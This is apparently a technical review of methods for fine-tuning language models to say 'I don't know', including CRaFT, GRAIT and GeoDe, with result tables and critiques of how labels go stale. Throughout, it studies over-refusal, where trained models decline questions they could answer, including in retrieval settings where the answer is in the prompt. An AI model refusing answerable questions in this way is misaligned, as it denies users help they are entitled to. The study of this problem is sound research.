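As a language model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every word fragment. The final layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt determines the probabilities of the next fragment. If two multiple-choice questions produce nearly the same final hidden state, the model gives nearly the same probabilities to A, B, C and D for both, even if the correct options differ. For example, a model might give A a probability of 55% and each other option 15% on two questions about treaties. If A is correct for the first and C for the second, the success rates would be 55% and 15%, so the first question would count as known and the second as unknown.

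The training targets are then "A" and "I don't know". A model that cannot tell the questions apart cannot learn both targets, so it learns how often each one occurs among similar questions. Zhu and colleagues' training sets contain four refusals for every answer, so the most probable reply for the whole group will often be a refusal.

They call this a static conflict and measure it with a conflict rate:

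conflict rate = (1/|U|) Σᵢ∈U 1[maxⱼ∈K cos(rᵢ, rⱼ) > s]

U is the set of unknown questions, K is the set of known ones, and r is a question's final hidden state. The term in square brackets equals 1 if at least one known question has a cosine similarity above s with unknown question i, and 0 otherwise. If 300 of 1,000 unknown questions have such a neighbour, the rate is 30%. Zhu and colleagues set s at 0.97 and found many conflicts across several combinations of model and dataset.

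Hidden states can be similar for reasons unrelated to knowledge, so a high rate does not prove that there is a problem. Every MMLU prompt ends with the same word, "Answer", which could make the hidden states of all the questions more similar. The rate also tends to rise with the number of known questions, since each one adds another chance of a match. Comparing the rate with the one obtained after shuffling the labels would show how much of it is meaningful. Earlier layers may hold information that distinguishes two questions with similar final states, and fine-tuning could teach the model to use it.

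### Selecting by certainty as well as correctness

CRaFT's remedy is to consider how certain the model is as well as how often it is right. For multiple-choice questions, certainty is the negative of the entropy of the option probabilities. For open questions, it is the average similarity between ten sampled answers. After splitting the questions at a success rate of 0.5, CRaFT keeps the known questions with the highest certainty and the unknown questions with the lowest. It discards the rest. (A separate rehearsal step deals with labels that change during training.)

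In the treaty example, the model is equally certain about both questions, so the selection is unlikely to keep both. Zhu and colleagues argue for using certainty on the mathematical ground that a small change in the hidden state can abruptly change the probability of the correct answer, while entropy changes smoothly. But for a fixed answer, both quantities change smoothly. Certainty is useful because, unlike the probability of the correct answer, it does not depend on which option is correct.

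CRaFT's selection will tend to discard a question that the model always gets wrong with the same answer, such as Sydney for Australia's capital, because the question counts as unknown but has high certainty. The model then gets little training in declining the questions on which it is most consistently wrong.

Zhu and colleagues tested certainty selection without the rehearsal step. Each cell gives the percentages of correct and wrong answers after training.

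| Test | Llama-2-7B, correctness only | Llama-2-7B, with certainty | Llama-3-8B, correctness only | Llama-3-8B, with certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44.5 / 39.6 | 39.7 / 31.0 | 63.9 / 21.6 | 57.5 / 15.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 55.8 / 38.1 | 51.4 / 32.3 | 79.4 / 16.2 | 75.8 / 14.9 |
| TriviaQA | 41.3 / 18.3 | 45.2 / 20.5 | 45.4 / 13.2 | 49.1 / 18.0 |
| Natural Questions | 16.2 / 27.6 | 21.2 / 38.8 | 17.2 / 25.6 | 22.3 / 41.6 |

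The Truthful Helpfulness Score (THS) improved by 0.5 to 6.8 points in six of the eight comparisons. It fell by about six points for Llama-3 on both TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

The refusal results fit the theory less well. If conflicting labels cause over-refusal, removing them should make the models answer more. They did answer more of the open questions, though they also gave more wrong answers. But they refused more on both multiple-choice tests, and Llama-3's abstention rate on MMLU rose from 14.5% to 27.2%.

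### Choosing refusals by their gradients

*GRAIT*, from largely the same group, selects refusal examples by estimating how training on each one would affect other questions. The gradient of the loss on an example is the direction of weight change that raises the loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. One training step on example a changes the loss on example b by approximately

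−η ⟨gₐ, g_b⟩

where η is the size of the step, gₐ and g_b are the gradients, and ⟨ , ⟩ is their inner product. When the gradients point in broadly the same direction, training on a also lowers the loss on b. GRAIT computes two scores for each unknown question x:

refusal influence = ⟨g(x), ū⟩

stable influence = ⟨g(x), ū − k̄⟩

Here g(x) is the gradient for teaching the model to say "I don't know" to x, and ū and k̄ are the averages of g over the unknown and known questions, respectively. GRAIT keeps the unknown questions with the highest refusal influence, because they should teach refusal most efficiently. In training, it gives more weight to those with high stable influence, because they should encourage refusal on unknown questions more than on known ones. The weight is proportional to exp(stable influence/0.05), scaled to average 1. For known questions, GRAIT keeps those with the highest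 success rates, without using gradients.

That last choice seems to matter most. GRAIT compares three selections of known questions for training Llama-3-8B on MMLU. Each cell gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Known questions kept | MMLU | MMLU THS | ARC-Challenge | ARC THS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest success rates (GRAIT) | 50.4 / 6.9 / 42.7 | 36.4 | 70.2 / 8.7 / 21.1 | 34.3 |
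| Random | 61.4 / 20.5 / 18.1 | 20.0 | 78.7 / 15.6 / 5.7 | 14.2 |
| Lowest success rates | 64.0 / 25.3 / 10.7 | 12.9 | 79.7 / 19.0 / 1.3 | −0.2 |

Ordinary replacement training, which selects both kinds of question at random, had a THS of 20.4 on MMLU and 12.2 on ARC-Challenge. Choosing refusals by gradient and known questions at random gave almost the same results, so the gradients appear to have added little here. The choice of refusals was also limited, because the training set needed 4,000 of the 5,175 MMLU questions on which Zhu and colleagues found that Llama-3 had a success rate below 0.5. It needed only 1,000 of nearly 9,000 known questions. The weighting also had little effect, changing the THS by between −0.5 and 1.4 points across eight tests.

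Keeping the borderline known questions made the model refuse less. GRAIT's developers suggest that these questions resemble the unknown ones and so weaken the training to refuse. The two papers thus use static conflict to explain opposite results, too much refusal in one and too little in the other. A simpler explanation is that training the model to answer borderline questions teaches it to attempt similar ones, so leaving them out makes it more cautious. On MMLU, the extra caution is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least 0.8 times as much harm as a correct one does good. On ARC-Challenge, the threshold is 1.2.

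On open-ended questions, GRAIT's advantage depends heavily on the baseline. In runs that trained only a small set of added weights, Llama-3's THS on TriviaQA was 18.5 with GRAIT and −0.5 with replacement training. When Zhu and colleagues trained all the model's weights, replacement training alone reached 18.8. On Natural Questions, GRAIT produced 21.9% correct answers and 38.8% wrong ones, while instructing the model to admit ignorance, without further training, produced 31.1% correct and 38.6% wrong.

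The developers also found that any selection of refusal examples has a limited benefit, because the examples that best teach a model to decline questions it can't answer are mostly the same ones that teach it to decline questions it can. Each example's effect on refusal of unknown questions had a correlation of 0.886 with its effect on refusal of known ones.

### GeoDe: a probe chooses the questions

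*Purging the Gray Zone* proposes GeoDe, short for Geometric Denoising, which looks for borderline questions in the hidden states instead of the answers. It uses a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict from a hidden state whether the model will answer correctly. The procedure for TriviaQA is:

1. Put 10,000 training questions to the initial model and label each one by whether its answer is correct.
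2. Fit the probe to the final-layer hidden states of those questions. It estimates the probability of a correct answer as σ(w·x + b), where x is the hidden state, w and b are learned, and σ is the logistic function.
3. Compute the signed distance d = (w·x + b)/‖w‖ for each of the remaining 77,622 questions. Where d = 0, the probe is undecided, and these points form a dividing plane.
4. Keep the 25% of questions farthest from the plane on either side, about 19,400 in all.
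5. Relabel them by the probe, so that questions with positive d count as known and those with negative d as unknown.
6. Fine-tune the initial model, with the reference answer as the target for known questions and "I don't know" for unknown ones.

An invented example uses hidden states with only two numbers and sets w = (3, 4) and b = −5. A question at (3, 4) has d = (9 + 16 − 5)/5 = 4, and one at (−1, −1) has d = −2.4. GeoDe would probably keep both, the first as known and the second as unknown. A question at (1, 0.6) has d = 0.08, so GeoDe would discard it.

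The probe does much worse near the plane. GeoDe's developers divided the questions into ten groups by distance, and in the nearest group the probe's AUROC was below 0.6, little better than chance.

They compared GeoDe with R-Tuning (in its replacement form) and with Probe-Tuning, which uses the probe to label every question and discards none. They based Probe-Tuning on *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (Newman, Ravichander and colleagues, 2025). The table gives a reliability score, which is the harmonic mean of abstention F1 and a matching F1 for answers. For the answer F1, precision is the share of attempted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of initially known questions that the trained model still gets right. They trained all the models only on TriviaQA.

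| Model and test | R-Tuning | Probe-Tuning | GeoDe | Gain over R-Tuning | Gain over Probe-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 74.4 | 75.7 | 77.1 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, Natural Questions | 58.7 | 62.5 | 64.0 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, SciQ | 63.5 | 64.5 | 68.3 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, SimpleQA | 25.4 | 22.6 | 30.7 | 5.3 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 75.0 | 73.3 | 77.6 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
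| Qwen3-8B, Natural Questions | 58.7 | 59.4 | 61.6 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, SciQ | 59.3 | 58.5 | 59.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, SimpleQA | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

GeoDe scored higher in every row, but most of the gains are modest. A second version, which reads the hidden state after the model has answered, gained 0.6 to 5.8 points over R-Tuning. Probe-Tuning beat R-Tuning in only four of the eight rows, so the benefit comes more from discarding questions than from the probe's labels.

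An experiment with equal amounts of data supports this. Qwen scored 77.6 on TriviaQA after training on the farthest quarter of the questions, 74.6 after training on a middle quarter and 73.2 after training on the nearest. The nearest quarter did surprisingly little harm, given how poor the probe is there. This may be because the probe's labels follow a consistent rule even where they are wrong, and the model can learn that rule and apply it to clearer cases. The quarters may also contain different proportions of refusals, which would itself affect the scores.

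The 25% cut-off also affects the results. Keeping 50% or 75% of the questions reduced Qwen's TriviaQA score to about 75.5, barely above R-Tuning, and keeping 6.25% reduced it to 68.1. The developers justify the choice of 25% with scores from the same test sets they use to compare the methods, so the gains may be slightly overstated.

A simple filter without a probe scored almost as well as GeoDe. It samples ten answers per question and keeps only the questions that the model gets right every time or wrong every time. After training on these, Qwen scored 76.2 on TriviaQA and 60.0 on Natural Questions, compared with 77.6 and 61.6 for GeoDe. The version of GeoDe that reads the hidden state after the answer scored 75.6 and 60.0. These results support discarding borderline questions more strongly than they support using a probe to find them. The probe's main advantage is that the model processes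 each remaining question once instead of answering it ten times.

### SimpleQA and the model that always refuses

SimpleQA contains short factual questions chosen because they were difficult for GPT-4. Llama-3 initially answered 6.8% of them correctly and Qwen3 5.6%. A model that refused every question would therefore have an abstention F1 of 96.5 by Llama's labels and 97.1 by Qwen's. The models trained with GeoDe scored 94.8 and 67.3, both lower than the scores for refusing every question.

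The reliability score ranks blanket refusal last, at 0, because a model that never answers has an answer F1 of 0. GeoDe scores 30.7 with Llama, but with few correct answers. The two F1 scores imply that Llama answered roughly 50 to 90 of the 4,326 questions correctly and got about four-fifths or more of its attempts wrong. Qwen attempted about half of the questions and got only about 7% of those right. Refusing everything would be better than using the trained Qwen if a wrong answer did at least a twelfth as much harm as a correct one did good. For Llama, about three-tenths as much harm would be enough. GeoDe improves on R-Tuning on SimpleQA, but neither trained model would be useful on such questions.

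### Does the probe inherit bad labels?

GeoDe's probe learns from the same kind of correctness labels that it is meant to improve on. Because the probe is a simple classifier fitted to thousands of questions, it can average out many lucky guesses, which fall more or less at random. But if the grader regularly rejects correct answers of a certain type, the probe will learn that such questions are unknown. The probe can also learn topics instead of facts, for example by placing every opera question far on the unknown side. GeoDe would then keep even the opera questions that the model can answer and give them the wrong target, because distance from the plane measures only the probe's confidence.

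Newman and colleagues found support for both sides of this argument. They worked with longer texts, such as biographies, and broke each one into single claims. A separate checking model compared the claims with Wikipedia, and they used its verdicts as labels to train a probe on the language model's middle layers. They then used either the probe or the checker to filter claims out of the language model's own texts, merged the remaining claims and fine-tuned the model on the result. If no claims remained, they trained the model to refuse.

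A probe can select better training data than the checker whose labels it learned from. In all nine combinations of model and subject, training on the probe's selection led to more accurate texts than training on the checker's, by 0.1 to 7.9 percentage points. For Mistral's biographies, the share of supported claims rose from 29.6% before training to 69.5% with the checker's selection and 76.6% with the probe's.

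The probe can also fail badly. For Llama-2, it rejected every claim taken from the Wikipedia biographies, although the researchers had assumed these claims were true. In a sample of about 100 claims on which the probe and the checker disagreed, those the probe accepted tended to be less detailed than those the checker accepted. Favoring vague claims is a systematic error, and training would pass it on to the model.

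### What is lost with the borderline questions

All three methods discard some of the questions for which it is hardest to decide whether the model should answer. Training on clear cases does not specify where the boundary between them lies, and GRAIT's results show that the choice of known questions can shift it substantially.

There is a good reply to this objection. If a wrong answer costs λ, the model should answer when p exceeds t = λ/(1 + λ). The average loss from making the wrong choice is

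|p − λ(1 − p)| = (1 + λ)|p − t|

which is 0 at the threshold and grows with distance from it. With λ = 1, wrongly abstaining on a question with p = 0.55 costs 0.1, while wrongly abstaining on one with p = 1 costs 1. It makes sense to concentrate training on the questions where mistakes cost more.

But the reply only works if the discarded questions have success rates near t. GeoDe discards questions when its probe has low confidence, and these may include some that the model always gets right. CRaFT can discard questions that the model always gets wrong with the same answer. If errors are serious enough to put t at 0.9, the model gets borderline questions right about nine times in ten. The ten-answer filter, which keeps only the extremes, would discard most of these questions.

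Testing models on borderline questions separately would help settle the matter, but the published evidence is indirect. GeoDe's ten distance groups test the probe, not the fine-tuned model. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for models that work with retrieved documents, examines which questions tuned models refuse. Two models fine-tuned with Trust-Align declined 395 and 401 answerable questions. Before this tuning, the models had answered 43.2% and 52.4% of these correctly, so fine-tuning suppressed many correct answers. These averages do not show whether the refused questions were borderline, because a model can score 50% either by getting every question right half the time or by always getting the same half right.

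*Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results by zone, but its zones are fixed when the benchmark is built and don't depend on each model's success rate. Three zones contain different kinds of answerable questions, and a fourth contains invented or incomplete ones. Qwen3-8B abstained on every question in the fourth zone and on 36% of the answerable questions. Its perfect score on the fourth zone may not reflect self-knowledge, because a simple classifier that used only words and letter sequences separated that zone from the others with an AUROC of 0.98.

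A direct test would measure the initial model's success rate on each held-out question, group the questions by that rate and report correct answers, errors and abstentions for each group. Ten answers per question would be too few, because sampling noise would put many questions in the wrong group. With 100 answers per question, the standard error for a success rate near 0.5 would be 0.05.

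## How training makes the labels out of date

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time before fine-tuning. With a threshold of 50%, the question counts as unknown, so its target is "I don't know". Training on other questions then raises the success rate on this one to 70%. The target was set before training and doesn't change, so every further pass through the data trains the model to decline a question it would now usually get right. Zhu and colleagues call this a dynamic conflict and blame it, along with opposite labels on similar questions, for over-refusal.

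### One target at three success rates

Training on a stale label lowers the right answer's score more as the model gets better at the question. A network computes a raw score for each possible reply and turns the scores into probabilities. One training step raises the target's score in proportion to 1 minus its current probability, and lowers every other reply's score in proportion to that reply's current probability. The table assumes that the model declines 10% of the time and otherwise gives either the right answer or one particular wrong answer. The second column shows the average value of answering when an error does as much harm as a right answer does good and abstaining is worth 0.

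| Success rate when the model answers | Value of answering | Push against the right answer | Push against the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.27 |

At a success rate of 0.3, a refusal target is sensible and mostly suppresses the wrong answer. At 0.7, it mostly suppresses the right answer, so it lowers the success rate as well as making refusal more likely. In a real run, the probability of refusing would also rise, which would weaken all these effects.

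Labels can also become out of date in the other direction, for example when the model's success rate on a question labeled "known" falls from 0.7 to 0.3. This does less damage because the target is still the correct answer, and training on it helps the model relearn the fact.

### Four reasons a success rate changes

Training may teach the model a fact that was labeled unknown. Replacement training can hardly cause this directly, because its targets for unknown questions contain no facts. R-Tuning's padded targets can cause it, because an example that ends "Physics. I am unsure" teaches both the answer and the doubt, and the doubt becomes less accurate as the model learns the answer. R-Tuning's single pass through the data limits the problem.

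Training may make it easier for the model to recall a fact it already has. Zhu and colleagues think this is the main change during fine-tuning, and they cite earlier studies in which fine-tuning mostly activated existing knowledge.

The model may also learn the answer format. A grader that requires an exact match with "Physics" rejects "He worked in physics", so training on a few hundred one-word answers could raise the measured success rate from 0.3 to 0.7 without any change in knowledge. If the rate rises for this reason, the label was already wrong before training.

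Finally, the model may lose knowledge. The ordinary fine-tuning on TriviaQA described earlier nearly halved Llama-3's correct answers on Natural Questions. Part of that drop was abstention, because the test prompt allowed the tuned model to decline and it declined about 30% of the questions. But only 30% of the answers it did give were correct.

More tests of the initial model would help separate these causes. If adding solved examples to the prompt brings its success rate up to 0.7, the problem was the format. If the right answer turns up occasionally in 100 samples, the model had the fact but seldom recalled it. If the answer never appears but the tuned model gives it reliably, training probably taught the model something new.

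### How training on one question changes another

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyse how a training step on one example changes a model's predictions on others. For a single word fragment, the change is approximately

Δ log π(y | xₒ) ≈ −η A(xₒ) K(xₒ, xᵤ) G(xᵤ, yᵤ)

Here xᵤ is the question in the training step, yᵤ is its target, and xₒ is another question whose reply we observe. π is the model's probability for a reply, and η is the step size. G is the gap between the model's current prediction for xᵤ and the target, and contains the pushes in the table above. K measures how much a weight change that affects the reply to xᵤ also affects the reply to xₒ. A converts changes in raw scores into changes in log-probability.

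The formula becomes simpler if we consider only whether the reply starts with the "I" of "I don't know". *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies the same analysis to refusals of harmless requests, also looks only at the first fragment, because earlier work found that it largely determines whether a reply is safe. Let rᵤ and rₒ be the probabilities of refusing the two questions, and let K be a single number κ for both possible starts. Training the model to refuse xᵤ then changes its response to xₒ by

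Δ log rₒ ≈ 2ηκ(1 − rᵤ)(1 − rₒ)

If both probabilities are 0.1 and ηκ is 0.05, one step raises the probability of refusing the other question from 10% to about 10.8%. The effect shrinks as the model learns to refuse xᵤ, but a training set can contain thousands of refusals. Training on correct answers affects other questions in the same way. Training on a known question about a physicist may strengthen the model's recall of related facts, including the answer to a question whose target is "I don't know".

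*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that builds on the paper, describes experiments that trained small models (410 million to 2.8 billion weights) on 5,000 examples from collections of preferred chat replies and tracked 500 of those examples closely. Rephrasings of the target reply to a given question became more probable early in training and less probable later. The reply to a different training question became steadily more probable, although it made no sense as an answer. The thesis attributes this steady rise to the resemblance between the two examples and to training on the reply with its own question, and offers this as a hypothesis for why some hallucinations occur.

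"I don't know" should spread even more easily, since it is the target for thousands of questions and makes sense as a reply to any of them. But these experiments used chat replies, not refusals or tests of factual knowledge. They make it plausible that a fixed label will become out of date but don't show how often that happens.

### CRaFT's rehearsal run

Zhu and colleagues' method, CRaFT, tries to predict which labels will go stale and removes those questions before the real training starts.

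1. Test the initial model on every training question, using option probabilities for MMLU and ten sampled answers for TriviaQA.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model for three epochs on about 1,000 questions that it already answers almost perfectly, using ordinary answers as targets. This is the rehearsal. For MMLU, the correct option must have a probability of at least 0.99.
3. Test the rehearsed copy on all the questions.
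4. Subtract each question's old success rate from its new one. (The printed formula subtracts the old certainty instead, evidently a misprint.)
5. Discard the unknown questions whose success rate rose or stayed the same.
6. Select from the remaining questions by certainty, as described in the previous section.
7. Discard the rehearsed copy and fine-tune the initial model on the selected questions, with "I don't know" as the target for the unknown ones.

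The rehearsal uses familiar questions to show how fine-tuning shifts the model's existing knowledge without adding new facts. Step 5 would drop a question that goes from three correct answers in ten to seven.

But on TriviaQA, the rule as written also removes every question that the model never gets right in the first test, including those it still never gets right in the second, because their scores can't fall. The only refusals left would be for questions that the model sometimes gets right. Zhu and colleagues justify the removal by saying that these questions' success rates are rising, which isn't true of the unchanged ones. A diagram caption in the same paper gives a rule that excludes only questions that improved, which seems more sensible.

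The rehearsal also differs from the training run it is meant to predict, because it contains only answers, whereas the real run has four refusals for every answer. Training on refusals has its own effects on how the model answers other questions, so success rates that rise in the rehearsal may not rise in the real run.

### How many labels change

Zhu and colleagues report that 69% of the MMLU questions with a success rate below 0.5 improved after rehearsal. They varied the number of rehearsal examples and counted how many questions improved, overall and among those below 0.5. The difference between the two counts is the number of questions at 0.5 or above that improved.

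| Dataset | Rehearsal examples | Improved, initially below 0.5 | Improved, initially 0.5 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 200 | 64% | 17% |
| MMLU | 500 | 63% | 23% |
| MMLU | 1,000 | 69% | 13% |
| MMLU | 1,629 | 69% | 9% |
| TriviaQA | 200 | 12% | 9% |
| TriviaQA | 1,000 | 12% | 9% |
| TriviaQA | 3,000 | 12% | 9% |
| TriviaQA | 8,000 | 23% | 4% |

These counts include any rise, however small. A correct option that goes from 3% to 4% counts as an improvement, although "unknown" is still clearly the right label. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many questions crossed the threshold and so needed a new label.

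On MMLU, scores rose for most low-scoring questions but for few high-scoring ones. A simpler explanation than growing knowledge could be that rehearsal made the model less certain, moving its option probabilities towards the middle. Questions already near 100% also had little room to rise. Ordinary fine-tuning on MMLU answers raised Llama-3's accuracy from 66.8% to 69.5%, a net gain equal to about one in twelve of the questions it had got wrong.

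On TriviaQA, sampling noise could account for the 12%. If a model's true success rate on a question stays at 0.3, a second set of ten answers will contain more correct answers than the first about 40% of the time. The share of improved questions was also the same after 200, 1,000 and 3,000 examples, which suggests that these short runs hardly changed the model. Testing the initial model twice with no training in between would show how much of the 12% is noise.

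### What removing the questions achieved

The table compares replacement training on ordinary correctness labels with the full CRaFT method, which also selects examples by certainty. Each cell gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Model and test | Correctness labels | CRaFT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, MMLU | 44.5 / 39.6 / 15.9 | 43.9 / 36.4 / 19.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, ARC-Challenge | 55.8 / 38.1 / 6.1 | 54.7 / 35.9 / 9.4 |
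| Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | 41.3 / 18.3 / 40.4 | 38.5 / 12.9 / 48.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | 16.2 / 27.6 / 56.2 | 15.8 / 22.4 / 61.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU | 63.9 / 21.6 / 14.5 | 53.3 / 9.6 / 37.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 79.4 / 16.2 / 4.4 | 74.1 / 12.7 / 13.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 45.4 / 13.2 / 41.4 | 43.5 / 10.9 / 45.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, Natural Questions | 17.2 / 25.6 / 57.2 | 19.0 / 27.5 / 53.5 |

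CRaFT, which Zhu and colleagues present as a remedy for over-refusal, made the models abstain more in seven of the eight tests. In those seven, the models gave fewer correct answers but also fewer wrong ones. On MMLU, Llama-3's abstentions more than doubled, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least 0.9 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

The next table gives the Truthful Helpfulness Score (THS) with each part of the method added separately.

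| Model and test | Correctness labels | With rehearsal filter only | With certainty only | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, MMLU | 11.3 | 11.5 | 13.0 | 12.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, ARC-Challenge | 11.1 | 13.9 | 13.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | 19.7 | 20.1 | 21.1 | 23.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | 4.7 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU | 20.4 | 25.0 | 27.2 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 12.2 | 6.5 | 13.9 | 21.4 |
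| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 18.8 | 20.5 | 12.8 | 21.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, Natural Questions | −0.1 | −0.1 | −5.8 | 0.4 |

Adding the rehearsal filter to certainty selection raised Llama-3's score by 6 to 9 points on every test. It raised Llama-2's score slightly on the open questions but lowered it on both multiple-choice tests. Used alone, the filter made little difference, except that Llama-3's score rose 4.6 points on one multiple-choice test and fell 5.7 on the other.

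Llama-3's multiple-choice gains also depend on the number of rehearsal examples. The published result used 1,000, which gave the best score of the four sizes. With 200 or 500 examples, the MMLU score was about 28, barely above the 27.2 from certainty selection alone. On ARC-Challenge, the other three sizes gave scores between 13.8 and 15.9, compared with 13.9 without rehearsal.

The published counts for MMLU are also inconsistent. The stated training set needed 4,000 of the 5,175 unknown questions, but 3,571 of the 5,175 improved after the 1,000-example rehearsal, so the filter would have left at most 1,604. The CRaFT training set was smaller than stated, had a different balance, or repeated some questions, and any of these could have affected the score.

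Adding the filter to certainty selection increased abstention in six of the eight tests and reduced it only for Llama-2 on multiple-choice questions. If stale refusals cause over-refusal, removing them should make a model abstain less. The filter may still help choose training data for some models. To show that it works by removing stale labels, an experiment would need to compare it with removing the same number of unknown questions at random.

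### Stale labels in the evaluation

Researchers often use the initial model's results to score the trained model as well. For example, *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) divides the test questions into known questions, which the initial model got right, and unknown questions, which it got wrong. It then checks whether the trained model keeps its accuracy on the known questions and abstains on the unknown ones.

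Suppose the initial model fails 50 of 100 test questions, and training makes 10 of those answerable. Under the original labels, a trained model that abstains on all 50 gets a perfect abstention score, although 10 of those abstentions are now unnecessary. A model that answers those 10 correctly is counted as wrongly failing to abstain on them.

Zhu and colleagues criticise Cheng and colleagues' truthful rate for this reason. The THS avoids the problem because it doesn't sort the test questions into known and unknown. But it can't show how many abstentions were justified. To measure that, researchers would have to retest the trained model with a prompt that requires an answer.

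### Training after the model has learned to abstain

After teaching a model to abstain, developers often fine-tune it again, for example on medical questions or company documents. The model can then learn facts that make some of its old refusals wrong. The later training can also weaken the model's tendency to abstain, so that it starts to guess at things it still doesn't know.

*SEAT* (2025) reports that a base model responded that it did not know when asked about facts outside its training. After standard fine-tuning on a separate set of facts, it gave confident, invented answers to the same kind of question. The paper's analysis suggests that fine-tuning displaced the internal representations associated with abstention.

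Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* that a fine-tuned model can still recognise unanswerable questions but becomes less likely to admit ignorance. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of trivia questions, and tested it on FalseQA, which contains questions with false premises. The fine-tuned model admitted ignorance much less often than the original. But linear probes trained on the original model's hidden states could still separate answerable from unanswerable questions when applied to the fine-tuned model. Refusal-aware training also restored much of the lost behaviour in only 60 updates.

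Much of the quick recovery was a general increase in refusal. Shi and colleagues report the abstention F1 and the difference between refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions. If FalseQA has equal numbers of each, these two figures imply that refusal-aware training raised the HotpotQA model's refusal rate from about 50% to 86% on unanswerable questions and from about 26% to 65% on answerable ones.

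Their own method resets a small set of neurons to the values they had before the HotpotQA training, then adjusts them to work with the rest of the network. It chooses neurons that matter for admitting ignorance, matter little for HotpotQA and changed a lot during fine-tuning. Accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 30.7% before either repair to 30.3% with the new method and 27.1% with refusal-aware training. On FalseQA, however, the new method's results imply refusal rates of about 89% and 71%, so it was no more selective. It did better on questions about invented concepts, with rates of about 82% and 46%.

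Questions with false premises are unanswerable for every model, so the experiment doesn't show that a model keeps track of which ordinary facts it has learned or forgotten. Relabelling after an update therefore still requires testing the model again.

No one seems to have published a direct test of whether a model keeps refusing a question after it learns the answer. Researchers could train a model to abstain on 1,000 questions it fails, then teach it half of the missing facts through ordinary statements instead of questions and answers. They would then ask all 1,000 questions twice, once allowing refusal and once requiring an answer. If the model still refused questions that it could answer when required to, its refusals would have persisted after it learned the facts. The half it was not taught would show whether the model had stopped abstaining even on questions it could not answer, as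 the *SEAT* results suggest it might.

### When the prompt supplies the answer

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents and puts the results in the prompt. These results can supply a missing fact without changing the model's weights, so a label based on what the model knows from its weights alone may be wrong when the search returns something useful.

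*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* tested Qwen-2.5-7B with different sets of documents. The researchers first classified each question as one the model should answer or refuse, using one answer at temperature 0 and 16 sampled answers without documents. They then compared the untuned model with two fine-tuned versions. One used R-Tuning in its replacement form, with no documents in the training prompts. The other used the same kind of targets but added irrelevant documents to the prompts. Each cell gives the percentage of all questions the model refused, then the percentage it refused among those it should have answered.

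| Documents in the test prompt | Untuned | R-Tuning | Tuned with irrelevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 / 0 | 19.0 / 10.5 | 10.3 / 3.9 |
| Ten irrelevant | 36.3 / 35.5 | 71.7 / 67.8 | 42.3 / 27.0 |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | 0 / 0 | 7.0 / 6.6 | 23.0 / 17.1 |

Irrelevant documents made even the untuned model refuse more than a third of the questions it could answer without documents, and R-Tuning almost doubled that share. Training with irrelevant documents reduced the share, but the resulting model refused 23% of the questions when one document did contain the answer, apparently because it had learned to ignore the documents and rely only on its own knowledge. Two other versions, trained with relevant documents and always given the correct answer as the target, never refused a question.

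The last row understates the problem because the researchers kept the labels from the test without documents. When R-Tuning's model refused a question that it couldn't answer from memory, they counted the refusal as correct even though the answer was in the prompt. By that standard, 52% of its refusals with a relevant document were correct. The researchers advise caution in interpreting these scores. The row is also the closest substitute for the missing persistence test, since it shows that supplying the fact removed most, but not all, of R-Tuning's refusals.

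The researchers got better results by assessing each question when a user asks it. They measured how much the model's sampled answers disagreed without documents, and how much that disagreement changed when they added documents. They used both measurements to decide whether to trust the model's own answer, use the documents or abstain. With ten irrelevant documents, this raised overall accuracy for the model tuned with irrelevant documents to 72.9%, compared with 67.3% for a single uncertainty threshold, and cut over-refusal from 46.2% to 17.6%. This method takes more computation per question, and someone still has to choose the thresholds.

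### Four labels instead of two

In *Divide-Then-Align*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) base the label on the retrieved documents as well as the model's knowledge. They sample answers without the documents to test whether the model knows the answer, and ask GPT-4o whether the documents contain or directly imply it. The two results give four categories, each with its own preference pairs for direct preference optimization.

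| Model knows the answer | Documents contain it | Preferred reply | Replies that rank below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Correct answer | "I don't know" |
| Yes | No | Correct answer | Wrong answers caused by the documents; "I don't know" |
| No | Yes | Correct answer | Wrong answers given with or without the documents; "I don't know" |
| No | No | "I don't know" | Wrong answers given with or without the documents; the correct answer |

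For Llama-2-7B on Natural Questions, the third category contains 2,125 of the 3,610 test questions. Labels based only on the model's own knowledge would teach the model to refuse all of these, although the answer is in the prompt.

Sun and colleagues tested this by training a Llama-2-7B model on two-way labels as well. Overall accuracy counts both correct answers and justified abstentions.

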